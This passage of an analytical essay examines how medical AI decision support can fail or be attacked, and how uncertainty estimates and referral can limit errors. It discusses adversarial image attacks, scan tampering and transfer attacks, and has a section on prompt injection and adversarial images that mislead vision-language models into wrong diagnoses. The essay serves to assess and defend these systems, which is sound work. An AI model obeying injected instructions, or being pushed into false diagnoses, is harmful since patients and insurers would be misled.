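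Vandenburgh treats attacks the same way. A doctor can rely on the output for a genuine image if tampering is so rare that the possibility is too remote to matter, but not if it is common, because an altered image could then easily have produced the same output. Human judgement has the same weakness, since a good liar can deceive a careful listener and a zoo could fool its visitors by disguising mules as zebras, but people at ordinary zoos still know a zebra when they see one. Where attack is likely, a hospital can secure the system against intruders instead of changing the model. Vandenburgh makes an exception for inputs that nobody can secure and that sophisticated adversaries want to manipulate, such as social media posts by bots trying to avoid detection.

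The comparison with people is fair, but it leaves out scale. A trick that fools one radiologist may not fool the next, but hundreds of hospitals might use the same model, and an attacker who found a weakness in the model could exploit it at all of them. The argument also lacks a threshold for how likely an attack must be before it counts as something that could easily happen.

Vandenburgh shares the worry that fragile models rely on the wrong signals, but would test for that reliance directly. In one such test, researchers combined healthy lungs with the backgrounds of Covid patients' X-rays, and the model's performance got worse. This showed that the model depended on the background, and the researchers didn't have to search for the worst possible change to each pixel.

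### What a real attacker would do

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object to the pixel budget itself. They found that well over fifty papers on defences used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it by at most ε. They then looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes nobody could notice, and found no convincing example.

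Their best-known example is a stop sign. Researchers had often justified their defences by imagining an attacker who alters a sign slightly so that self-driving cars misread it. But the attacker could knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works against every model. Developers already have to handle missing signs, because signs blow down in the wind. The medical equivalent might be a fraudster who submits another patient's scan to show an insurer a tumour.

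Defences built against small changes to each pixel can also fail against crude changes. Mądry and colleagues had trained a network to read handwritten digits even when an attacker changed each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background, leaving the digits readable, and the network got every image wrong. They also drew a line across the image at a random angle. This attack needed no information about the model, and the median number of attempts before an error was six.

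Carlini and colleagues' argument for pixel budgets still partly holds despite this criticism, because failing under a small budget is a bad sign for a model that will face attackers. But that isn't a reason for a hospital to require the test for a model that won't face any.

### Disturbances that happen by chance

Even without attackers, a hospital needs to know whether ordinary disturbances could change a prediction. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, propose a measure that they call real-world robustness. For an input x and a random disturbance x′, it is the probability that the prediction stays the same:

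R(x) = 1 − P( f(x + x′) ≠ f(x) )

An expert first describes the disturbances that could plausibly affect this input, such as measurement error. A program then draws thousands of random examples from that description, runs the model on each and records how often the prediction stays the same. The program needs no access to the model's internal workings. *Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions* (2022) uses the same measure, which it calls probabilistic robustness.

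The result can differ greatly from the margin. In the linear mammogram model described earlier, the image had a margin of only 0.005 per pixel, but random changes twice that size hardly moved the logit. Its real-world robustness to this noise is therefore very close to 1.

Two inputs with the same margin can also differ in how often measurement error changes their predictions. Suppose a model predicts "high risk" only if two blood measurements both exceed their thresholds, and each measurement has independent, normally distributed error. One patient exceeds the first threshold by one standard deviation of that error and the second by a wide margin. A second patient exceeds both by one standard deviation. Both patients are equally far from the decision boundary, but measurement error would change the prediction 16% of the time for the first patient and 29% for the second, because an error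 in either measurement could change the second patient's prediction.

Scher and Trügler tried the measure on a small neural network that used ten weather variables to predict whether visibility at Graz airport would fall below 10 km. The weather data came with uncertainty estimates, so the disturbances were realistic. Many predictions had a robustness of nearly 1, and none fell below 0.5. The distance to the nearest adversarial example couldn't have shown this. Robustness and distance also ranked some predictions differently on two standard datasets, so a hospital that used distance to choose which cases to double-check could choose the wrong ones.

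Like a certificate, real-world robustness shows only that a prediction is stable. The measure also depends on how well the expert has described the disturbances. Scher and Trügler's claim that sampling works only for inputs with few dimensions, which would rule out medical images, seems too pessimistic. With 10,000 samples, the number they used on the standard datasets, the standard error is at most half a percentage point however many pixels an image has, and randomised smoothing already samples noisy copies of large photographs. The harder problems are describing what a faulty scanner does to a million pixels and finding failures too rare to appear in the sample.

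### The operational profile and the attack rate

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply a similar idea to a whole system, mainly with robots in mind. They borrow the operational profile from software engineering, which is a probability distribution over the inputs that a system will meet in use. The failure probability is the chance that the model misclassifies an input drawn at random from that distribution:

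F = Σ p(x) · e(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of meeting input x, and e(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. Suppose a mammogram model is wrong on 4% of images from one type of scanner and 14% from another. Its failure probability is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 14% = 5% at a hospital that takes 90% of its images on the first type and the rest on the second, and 9% at a hospital that uses the two types equally.

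Dong and colleagues argue that every practical application tolerates some risk, so a developer should show that failures are rare enough instead of trying to prove that none exist. Their method still uses evidence of robustness, namely how often the model fails on inputs close to ordinary ones, because they think a reliability estimate would be unconvincing without it.

Attackers can be part of the operational profile too. Let a be the attack rate, the share of inputs that someone has altered to cause an error. Then

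F = (1 − a) × (error rate on ordinary cases) + a × (error rate on attacked cases)

In an invented example, Model A errs on 5% of ordinary cases and 90% of attacked ones. Model B, which has had adversarial training, errs on 7% and 40%. The table gives the expected number of errors in 10,000 cases.

| Attack rate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 700 |
| 1% | 585 | 733 |
| 5% | 925 | 865 |
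| 10% | 1,350 | 1,030 |

Model B makes two more errors than model A per 100 ordinary cases and 50 fewer per 100 attacked cases. If a is the fraction of cases that are attacked, the two models make the same number of errors when 0.02 × (1 − a) = 0.50 × a, which gives a = 0.02/0.52, or about 3.8%. In a screening programme with 100,000 mammograms, someone would have to tamper with about 3,800 of them before B made fewer errors than A.

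The break-even rate varies widely with how much ordinary accuracy the defence loses. Mao and colleagues' adversarially trained networks lost 2.6 percentage points at the smaller budget and 12.6 at the larger. If an undefended network got every attacked image wrong, the break-even rates would be about 3.5% and 26%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a published comparison in which one defended model was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, and another was not the best choice at any attack rate. These figures assume a particular attack, and a stronger one could change them.

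### When the attacker chooses the case

An average treats all errors as equally harmful, but an attacker can pick the cases where an error does the most damage. If an error on an attacked case does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, Model B causes less total harm once the attack rate exceeds about 0.4%, or 400 mammograms in 100,000. If it does a hundred times as much harm, the threshold falls to 0.04%, or 40 mammograms. A hospital would need to estimate both the attack rate and the harm, and it is unlikely to have good data on either.

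Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, objects on related grounds in their paper that the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against several models. A fragile model might also attract more attacks than a robust one, in which case it would be wrong to use the same value of *a* for both. But Goodfellow thinks developers should estimate the real conditions of use, since it is usually too optimistic to assume that attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume that they always are.

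Being able to choose the input also helps an attacker who doesn't alter it. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits an ordinary input and hopes that the model gets it wrong. If the attacker has 20 genuine images to choose from and the errors are independent, the chance that model A gets at least one wrong is 64%. For model B it is 77%, because B makes more ordinary errors. Adversarial training could therefore make fraud easier for someone who can choose which scan to send.

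### Motive and access

Insurance fraud is the clearest motive for an attack. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) describes how US healthcare providers bill insurers using codes, and how insurers often demand a specific test as proof of the diagnosis before they pay. Some providers already upcode, often by searching for subtle combinations of codes that raise the payment. The paper suggests that upcoding is arguably an attack on the insurer's reimbursement algorithm. *Jekyll* (2021) notes that insurers may also use algorithms to verify diagnoses automatically. If an insurer used a model to decide whether a scan justified an operation, a dishonest clinic would profit from making the model classify a harmless mole as malignant.

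The clinic would also have access, because it supplies the scan. An outsider who wanted to change a hospital's own reading of a mammogram would first have to get into the hospital's network. The same classifier could therefore need strong resistance to attack at an insurer and much less inside a well-secured hospital.

Hospitals aren't always well secured, though. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) intercepted and altered CT scans during a covert penetration test, a simulated break-in, on a working hospital network. They had also built an image generator that could add lung cancer to a three-dimensional scan or remove it. The altered scans were highly effective at deceiving three expert radiologists and an advanced AI model.

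This is good evidence that an attacker could gain access, at least at one hospital, but poor evidence for adversarial training. The attack added or removed the visible signs of cancer, so a model that reported a tumour in an altered scan would have read it correctly. Resistance to small pixel changes wouldn't have helped. Vandenburgh's suggestion of securing the system fits this case well, because if the scanner had digitally signed each scan, the hospital could have detected the change before a radiologist or a model read it.

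### Transfer and skill

An attack prepared on a substitute model is useful only if it also works on the hospital's model. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tested this on four medical image datasets with seven networks. When they altered images to fool one convolutional network and gave them to another, the average success rate ranged from 52.8% on chest X-rays to 95.4% on skin images. Between transformers, a newer type of network, the average was at least 84.5% on every dataset. They didn't test transfer between convolutional networks and transformers.

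These rates are much higher than those that Szegedy and colleagues found with digit classifiers, but they probably overstate the danger. Curl and colleagues used networks trained on everyday photographs and didn't retrain them on medical images. Such networks would probably misclassify many medical images without any attack, and the success rate included those errors because it was the share of altered images that a network got wrong. Success between convolutional networks also stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% when the budget for altering each image rose sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255. If the alterations had caused most of the errors, larger ones should have caused noticeably more. Transfer between medical models is plausible, but this experiment doesn't show how often it would work against a product that a hospital had bought.

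Attackers may also need less expertise than before. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) asked AI agents to run four security tests on models that predicted breast cancer or death in intensive care. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 runs correctly, at total costs of $12 and $8 respectively. The GPT-4o agent completed 11 of 18. Eniolade aimed to help hospitals check their own models, but the same ability could help an attacker. However, each agent received the model, patient data and written instructions for every test, whereas an outsider would have to obtain the model or build a substitute.

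### Recorded attacks

There appears to be no public record of anyone using an adversarial example against a decision support system in clinical use. Criminals do attack hospitals, and Mirsky and colleagues mention numerous attacks in 2018 that exposed patient data or interrupted care. People also try to fool automated classifiers when they can profit from it, as email spammers and pirates of televised sport do. But the evidence that altered medical inputs can mislead clinical models comes from experiments.

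The lack of recorded cases is only weak evidence that the attack rate is low. A successful attack would look like an ordinary diagnostic error, and Eniolade says that hospitals deploy clinical models without formal adversarial testing. A hospital could get better evidence by auditing a random sample of its inputs. If the attack rate were 3.8%, a sample of 78 images would contain at least one altered image with 95% probability. At 0.4%, the hospital would need a sample of about 750. The audit would work only if the hospital could recognise an altered image, for instance by comparing it with a protected copy from the scanner.

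A rate as high as 3.8% is hard to believe for ordinary breast screening, since few people would gain from changing thousands of strangers' mammograms. Insurance claims are different because the people who supply the inputs also get paid. A rate measured in one setting is therefore a poor guide to the rate in the other.

### Models that read documents and images

Language models that give medical advice are harder to secure because they accept so many kinds of input. A patient might upload a referral letter, or the model might retrieve a web page, and either could contain hostile text that the model treats as an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) say that earlier work on such attacks typically relied on white-box or controlled settings and focused on harmful content rather than wrong diagnoses. That work therefore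 gives little idea of how often a document could change a diagnosis in ordinary use.

Ghosh and colleagues instead altered 1,000 medical images to attack six vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. They prepared the images without access to the target models, and another language model scored how successfully each attack produced a plausible but wrong diagnosis. Their method scored 0.79 on InternVL and 0.75 on Qwen, two open general-purpose models, and 0.68 on BioMedLlama-Vision, a medical one. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model, it scored between 0.46 and 0.48. Older attacks scored between 0.37 and 0.40 on GPT-5.

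These scores depend on the judgement of the model that assigned them, and they don't measure the share of patients who would receive a wrong diagnosis. But unlike Curl and colleagues' results, they rose with the size of the change. On Qwen, they rose from 0.43 with a budget of 4/255 to 0.74 with 16/255, which suggests that the alterations themselves caused much of the effect. The results for the closed models also show that keeping a model's parameters secret doesn't fully protect it.

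How much this matters again depends on where the inputs come from. A hospital can restrict a vision-language model to scans from its own machines. A public service that accepts any image or document can't check where each one came from, which puts it close to Vandenburgh's exception for inputs that nobody can secure. A claimant who needs a diagnosis for an insurer has a reason to fool such a service, unlike a patient asking about their own rash.

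## The case for flagging uncertain outputs

A patient who photographs their own rash has no reason to fool the model, but the model can still be wrong if the photograph is blurred or the training data contained few similar rashes. Because no model is right on every input, people who want decision support to flag its uncertain outputs argue that a safe model withholds its answer or passes the case to a person when it is likely to be wrong.

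In *Second opinion needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) argue that a medical model should be able to report "I don't know", just as a doctor with an unusual patient asks a colleague. Developers don't have to predict which problem will arise, because a new scanner, a rare disease or a patient with mirrored organs should each raise the model's uncertainty. Many methods for estimating uncertainty work on a model that is already trained, so they avoid the loss of accuracy that adversarial training often causes. Decision support also already involves a person who can review the flagged cases.

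Flagging depends on the uncertainty estimate being high for the cases the model gets wrong. Kompa and colleagues also expect it to be high for attacked inputs, which is harder to achieve because an attacker can target the estimate itself.

### Noise and lack of knowledge

Two women can have mammograms that look the same even though only one of them has cancer. A model can't tell them apart however many mammograms it trains on. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, or noise in the data. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, such as when the training set contains only three images of a rare tumour. More images of that tumour would reduce this uncertainty.

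If a model is uncertain because the image is ambiguous, the patient needs another test, such as an ultrasound. If it is uncertain because it was trained on too few examples of a rare tumour, a radiologist who has seen that tumour before may be able to diagnose it from the same image.

Kompa and colleagues illustrate uncertainty from lack of knowledge with a model of heart disease risk. They drew 1,000 random resamples of a dataset, trained a simple model on each and used it to predict two patients' risks. One patient's average predicted risk was 55%, with a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points, and the other's was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15.3. The second patient's result depended much more on who happened to be in the training data, so Kompa and colleagues would ask for more information before acting on it.

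### Confidence and entropy

The simplest uncertainty estimate comes from the model's own output. A classifier with K labels computes a logit z for each and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The model's confidence is the largest of these probabilities. Entropy uses all of them:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

With two labels, entropy ranges from 0 bits when the model is certain to 1 bit when it gives each label a probability of 50%. The linear mammogram model described earlier gave one woman a 62% probability of cancer, which corresponds to an entropy of 0.96 bits. A probability of 98% would give 0.14 bits.

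High entropy can come from noise or from lack of knowledge, and the entropy alone doesn't show which. Low entropy can also be misleading, because networks are often overconfident. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that networks from a decade earlier had been fairly well calibrated but that newer, larger ones were not. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, further training can still lower the loss by raising the network's confidence in those classifications. In one training run, this late stage reduced the error on test images from 29% to 27% but made the probabilities less accurate.

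### Measuring and correcting calibration

To measure this problem, Guo and colleagues sort a model's predictions into M bins by confidence. In each bin Bₘ, they compare the average confidence with the share of predictions that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ|/n) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Suppose a model makes 600 predictions with an average confidence of 95%, of which 88% are right, and 400 with an average confidence of 70%, of which 68% are right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.07 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.05. Its maximum calibration error, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin, is 0.07. Guo and colleagues suggest using the maximum for high-risk uses, where an average could hide a serious error.

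Good calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. If 7 in 1,000 women have cancer, a model that gives every woman a 0.7% chance of cancer has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but it can't distinguish the women who have cancer from those who don't.

Temperature scaling is a simple way to reduce overconfidence. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes it as dividing every logit by a positive constant T, the temperature. According to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), the developer chooses the T that best fits held-out data, and the scaling doesn't affect accuracy. For example, a logit of 4 in a two-label model gives a probability of 98%. With T = 2, the logit falls to 2 and the probability to 88%, but the label stays the same.

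With two labels, temperature scaling doesn't change how cases rank by confidence, so a hospital that refers the 200 least confident cases to a radiologist would refer the same 200 before and after scaling. Scaling helps if the hospital uses a threshold such as "refer anything below 90%", because predictions made with 90% confidence are then correct roughly 90% of the time. That might not hold at another hospital with different data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* cites evidence that both accuracy and calibration get worse under distribution shift.

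### Disagreement between predictions

Other methods produce several predictions for the same case and measure how much they differ. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times on the same image, each time setting a random selection of the network's internal outputs to zero. A deep ensemble uses several networks trained separately on the same data. Both methods use the average of the predictions as the answer and their standard deviation as the measure of uncertainty.

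Suppose ten networks all give a woman a 50% probability of cancer. For another woman, five give 95% and five give 5%. In both cases the average is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit. But the predictions for the first woman all indicate that the image is ambiguous, while those for the second are fairly confident and conflict with each other. Researchers can distinguish these cases by subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of the average. This difference, called mutual information, is 0 bits for the first woman and about 0.71 bits for the second, so the second case shows a greater lack of knowledge.

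Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, points out that different families of methods report different measures, such as mutual information for Bayesian networks and variance for ensembles, which makes them hard to compare. The choice of measure can change which patients get referred. Fransen, Bosma and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway*, used an ensemble of 15 networks to read prostate scans at three hospitals. For one patient, the average probability of significant cancer was 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.05. By the thresholds they calculated, the average was too close to 0.5 to count as certain at any of the hospitals, but the standard deviation was low enough to count as certain at two of the three.

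The networks in an ensemble can agree and still be wrong, though. If they were all trained on the Covid X-rays described earlier, they could all rely on the same irrelevant background and make the same mistakes.

A similar method works for language models. A program sends the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its word choice, and groups the answers by meaning, since two answers can use different words for the same diagnosis. If seven of ten answers give pneumonia, two give a blood clot in the lung and one gives heart failure, the entropy is 1.16 bits, compared with zero if all ten give pneumonia. The method misses errors that the model makes consistently, such as a false claim it learned in training.

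### Inputs from outside the model's domain

Softmax probabilities always add up to 100%. If someone sends a chest X-ray to a mammography system, the model still has to divide 100% between "cancer" and "no cancer", and it might assign most of it to one of them. Developers can add a separate check on whether the input resembles the training data. The last layers of a network turn an image into a list of numbers called features. A program can measure how far a new image's features are from those of the training images, and flag the new image if the distance is too large.

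In *TRUST*, Harikumar and Rana (2025) propose a version that doesn't require the training images. The method slightly alters the new image until the model is almost certain of its original prediction. It then measures the angle between the features of the original and altered images. A large angle suggests that the original was unusual. The search resembles an adversarial attack, except that the changes make the prediction more certain instead of overturning it. The image's distance from the decision boundary is another possible signal.

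### Coverage and error

A system that can abstain needs a rule for when to do so. Kompa and colleagues describe one that assigns a penalty of 0 to a correct answer, 1 to a wrong answer and α to an abstention. If the model's confidence is p and it is well calibrated, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so abstaining has the lower expected penalty whenever p is below 1 − α. If the penalty for referring a case is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the model should refer every case on which its confidence is below 90%. A real hospital would need to set a larger penalty for missing a cancer than for a false alarm.

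Another approach is to choose the error rate first and then find the model's coverage, the share of cases it can answer. In a hypothetical example, a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. The hospital refers the 200 least certain cases to radiologists, and these contain 70 of the errors. The model answers the other 800 and gets 30 wrong, so its error rate falls from 10% to 3.75%. If the hospital had picked the 200 cases at random, they would have contained about 20 errors, and the rate would have stayed at about 10%.

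Referral takes up reviewers' time. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists in Germany's breast screening programme spent an average of 39 seconds on exams that the model had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. At 67 seconds each, 200 referrals take 3.7 hours. The table continues the invented example, assuming that further referrals catch fewer errors.

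| Cases referred | Errors among them | Errors among the cases the model answers | Error rate on those cases | Reading time per additional error referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 of 1,000 | 10% | – |
| 200 | 70 | 30 of 800 | 3.75% | 3 minutes |
| 400 | 85 | 15 of 600 | 2.5% | 15 minutes |
| 600 | 92 | 8 of 400 | 2.0% | 32 minutes |

The 3.75% error rate covers only the cases the model answers. If radiologists get 20 of the 200 referred cases wrong, the whole system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, or 5%. Referral reduces the total as long as the radiologists get fewer than 70 of the 200 wrong, but these cases may be hard for them too.

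The results also depend heavily on the uncertainty score. Harikumar and Rana compared several scores on the CIFAR-10 photographs. A network using dropout was 89.0% accurate on all the images and 97.9% accurate on the 80% with the highest confidence. Accuracy on the top 20% was only slightly higher, at 98.2%, because some of the errors were among the most confident predictions. With a score based on the density of the training data, accuracy on the top 20% was 99.95%. With ViM, a score designed to detect out-of-domain images, accuracy rose only from 92.1% on all the images to 92.3% on the top 80%, hardly better than referring images at random. A score that detects misdirected X-rays may therefore be poor at identifying which mammograms the model has misclassified.

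### Conformal prediction

None of these scores guarantees an error rate. Conformal prediction does, by returning a set of labels instead of one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most common version, split conformal prediction. Suppose a hospital wants the set to miss the true label at most 10% of the time, so α = 0.1:

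1. Set aside n = 99 mammograms with known diagnoses that the model didn't see in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each one a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores and find the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.70.
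4. For a new mammogram, return every label whose score would be at most 0.70, which means every label with a probability of at least 30%.

If the model gives a new patient an 85% probability of cancer, the prediction set contains only "cancer". If it gives 62%, the set contains both labels, and the hospital can refer the case to a radiologist.

The guarantee comes from ranking the new patient's true score together with the 99 others. If the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the true label. This holds even for a very bad model, although its sets will often be useless because they contain both labels.

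Exchangeability holds if the calibration cases and the new case are independent random draws from the same population, the condition Angelopoulos and Bates use. It can fail if the hospital buys a new scanner after collecting its calibration cases. Kompa and colleagues warn that the method is not generally robust to such shifts, though researchers have extended it to shifts that change the mix of inputs but not the relation between inputs and labels.

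The guarantee also applies to the average over all cases, not to each patient. If the sets contain the true label for 95% of the easy cases and 70% of the hard ones, and a fifth of cases are hard, the average is still 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates acknowledge that the basic method tends to fall below the target on hard groups. In an extreme example from screening, if 7 in 1,000 women have cancer, returning "no cancer" for everyone gives the right label 99.3% of the time and misses every cancer. A hospital can instead set a separate threshold for each diagnosis, but it would have to screen about 14,000 women to find 99 calibration cases with cancer.

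Using the sets to decide when to abstain can also push the error rate on the cases the model answers above the 10% target. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 sets miss the true label, as the target allows, and that 400 sets contain both labels. A set with both labels can't be wrong, so all 100 errors are among the 600 patients whose sets contain a single label. If the model answers only for those patients, its error rate is 16.7%, even though the 90% guarantee still holds across all 1,000.

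### Results from clinical data

Researchers have started to test referral on large sets of clinical images. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from a society of radiologists, describes a study of 41,469 past exams from the Dutch screening programme. A model gave each exam a probability of cancer and an entropy-based uncertainty score. When the uncertainty was low, the model's answer stood. Otherwise, two radiologists read the exam as usual. The researchers chose the thresholds on half the data and tested them on the other half.

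The model was certain about 38% of the exams. The combined system would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 for two radiologists, and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 instead of 23.9. The model's AUC was 0.96 when it was certain and 0.87 when it wasn't, so the uncertainty score separated easier exams from harder ones. The model also missed two cancers that the score would have sent to radiologists.

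The model was slightly less sensitive than the two radiologists even on the exams it was certain about (85.4% versus 88.9%). Those exams included roughly 77 cancers, so the gap is about three cancers and could be chance. In one case, the model was confident that a 52-year-old woman didn't need more tests, but she had an early cancer that the radiologists had caught. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain score, so the savings would be smaller in a clinic that sees many of them. Sarah Verboom, one of the researchers, told AJMC (2025), a US healthcare journal, that the numbers probably won't apply directly to the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each exam.

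Eisemann and colleagues studied a similar system in actual use, with 461,818 women. The model tagged 56.7% of the exams as normal, but radiologists remained responsible for reading all of them. The radiologists found 45 cancers among the exams tagged as normal, about 1 in 5,800 of those exams and 1.6% of all cancers found. In a simulation where nobody read those exams, the detection rate was still 16.7% higher than in ordinary screening, with 15% fewer recalls.

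These results are encouraging, but 45 is a minimum because it leaves out any cancers that the radiologists also missed. They may have looked less closely at exams tagged "normal". They found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 tagged exams when at least one of them used the system that displayed the tag, and 0.23 when neither did. The radiologists chose when to use the system, so the difference could have other causes. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the system.

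In the group that used the system, the model tagged 59% of exams as normal. Based on the average reading times, skipping those exams would save only about 46% of the reading time, because radiologists already read them quickly.

The gains were less consistent for prostate scans. Fransen and colleagues simulated referral on 1,612 scans and looked for the largest share that the ensemble could read alone without missing more cancers than the radiologists. That share was 20% at one hospital and 10% at another, with no significant benefit at the third. These savings also required accepting more false alarms. At the first hospital, specificity could fall from 58% to 48%, which would mean more biopsies for men without significant cancer. When the researchers allowed a fall of only 5 percentage points, none of the hospitals had a significant benefit. Fransen and colleagues conclude that each hospital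 needs its own threshold.

*Adaptive geometric-attention network for two-stage lung nodule segmentation and malignancy classification* reports a smaller simulation that used uncertainty to sort lung nodules. The model cleared 38.8% of cases without a radiologist, and 0.3% of these were missed cancers. The simulation also estimated that the overall rate of missed cancers would fall from 5.7% to 2.8% as radiologists concentrated on the harder cases, but only a trial with radiologists could confirm this.

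### How often systems show their uncertainty

Kompa and colleagues noted in 2021 that four of the most cited medical models published since 2016 had no way to abstain. Later reviews suggest that the ability to abstain is still unusual. For *Show and tell* (2025), Marconi and Cabitza searched nine leading medical informatics journals for articles on machine learning published between 2010 and 2023. Only 17 of 6,459 articles, or 0.3%, matched their search terms for uncertainty, and 3.7% matched those for testing on outside data. The true share for uncertainty is probably higher, because the search covered only a few phrases in titles, abstracts and keywords. Marconi and Cabitza acknowledge that it missed studies of conformal prediction.

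Gray, Page and colleagues got a very different figure in *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, where they reviewed 130 systems that clinicians or patients could already use. They counted 90 as expressing some uncertainty, but that includes 68 that gave only a bare probability, such as "risk of 70%".

A bare probability can be hard to interpret. One tool in the review estimates the risk of sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep. Gray and colleagues point out that an output of 31% could mean 31% of similar patients have the disorder or that this patient has it on 31% of nights. The figure alone also doesn't show how stable the estimate is. A doctor could reasonably rely on it if the range were 29% to 33%, but should ignore it if the range were 5% to 95%.

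Only one of the 130 systems had been tested to see whether its "unsure" output improved decisions, in that case by reducing missed diagnoses.

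## Inspecting the decision boundary around a case

Inspecting the decision boundary around a case means running the model on slightly different inputs, or comparing the case with nearby training data, to find out how easily the advice could have been different. A confidence score doesn't show this because it comes from running the model on one input. Researchers hope inspecting the boundary will expose some of the errors that a model makes with high confidence.

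For the linear mammogram model described earlier, inspecting the decision boundary gives no information beyond the model's confidence. One woman's image had a logit of 0.5, which gives it a margin of 0.5 in the L2 norm and 0.005 per pixel in the L∞ norm. Each margin is the logit divided by a number that depends only on the model's weights (1 for L2 and 100 for L∞). These divisors are the same for every image, so the images with the smallest margins also have the lowest confidence.

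In a deep network the divisor varies from case to case, so a confident prediction can lie very close to the boundary.

### Estimating the margin

Let f(x) be the logit, which is positive for "cancer" and negative for "no cancer", so that the boundary is where f(x) = 0. The norm of the gradient ∇f(x) is the rate at which the logit changes in its steepest direction. If that rate stayed constant, the distance to the boundary would be

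margin ≈ |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖

Suppose two women's images both have a logit of 2, which means a probability of cancer of 0.88. The gradient norm is 1 for the first image and 20 for the second, so their estimated margins are 2 and 0.1. Although the model gives both women the same probability, the answer for the second could be altered by a change one twentieth the size of the one needed for the first.

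This first-order estimate needs only one gradient, but it is wrong if the rate changes on the way to the boundary. DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published as an attack in 2016, deals with this by repeating the estimate. It moves the image to the estimated boundary, computes a new gradient there and continues until the label changes. The total distance moved measures the margin. Suppose the logit after moving a distance t is 4e⁻ᵗ − 2. It starts at 2 and falls at a rate of 4, so the first estimate is 0.5. The logit falls more slowly as t grows, and the next two estimates are 0.68 and 0.69, close to the true distance of 0.693.

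Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, object that DeepFool and similar attacks stop when the label changes, which may not happen at the nearest part of the boundary. They search for the nearest point directly:

minimise ‖x̂ − x‖ over all x̂ with f(x̂) = 0

Any point on the decision boundary is called a flip point because the model's decision flips there. The closest flip point is the one nearest the case being inspected.

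They used it to check the first-order estimate on a small network that distinguished ships from planes. The estimate was about half the measured distance for images very near the boundary, and could be too small by a factor of 20 or more for images further away. Searching along the gradient's direction until the label changed worked much better, giving distances that averaged 1.06 times the distance to the closest flip point. But for 7% of the images, this search left the range of valid pixel values before it reached the boundary. The network was only 84% accurate and used 200 summary values per image instead of pixels, so the exact factors may not carry over to a medical model. Still, a hospital that ranked cases by the first-order estimate could easily put them in the wrong order.

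A search can also miss the nearest boundary point, since a curved boundary can have many points that are closer to the case than the boundary points around them. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary ran several optimisation programs on each image, and the programs almost always agreed, which is good evidence but not proof that they found the nearest point. The distance a search finds is therefore an upper bound on the margin, whereas a certified radius is a lower bound.

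Measuring the margin is more informative than testing whether an attack succeeds within a fixed budget. For one image of a ship, an attack with an L2 budget of 0.5 found an adversarial change of size 0.494, but the closest flip point was only 0.178 away. Another image was 2.14 from its closest flip point, so the same attack would fail without showing how much larger a change the image could withstand. A developer who knows the margin of every test image can calculate robust accuracy for any budget ε as the share of images that the model classifies correctly with a margin above ε.

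### The smallest change that alters the advice

The closest flip point also shows which features would have to change. This is easiest to interpret when the inputs are measurements people recognise. *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2020) uses it to explain predictions about credit, income and default. The paper also computes constrained flip points, for which only chosen features may change. A doctor could, for example, hold a patient's age fixed and ask what change in blood pressure or cholesterol would move the patient out of the high-risk group.

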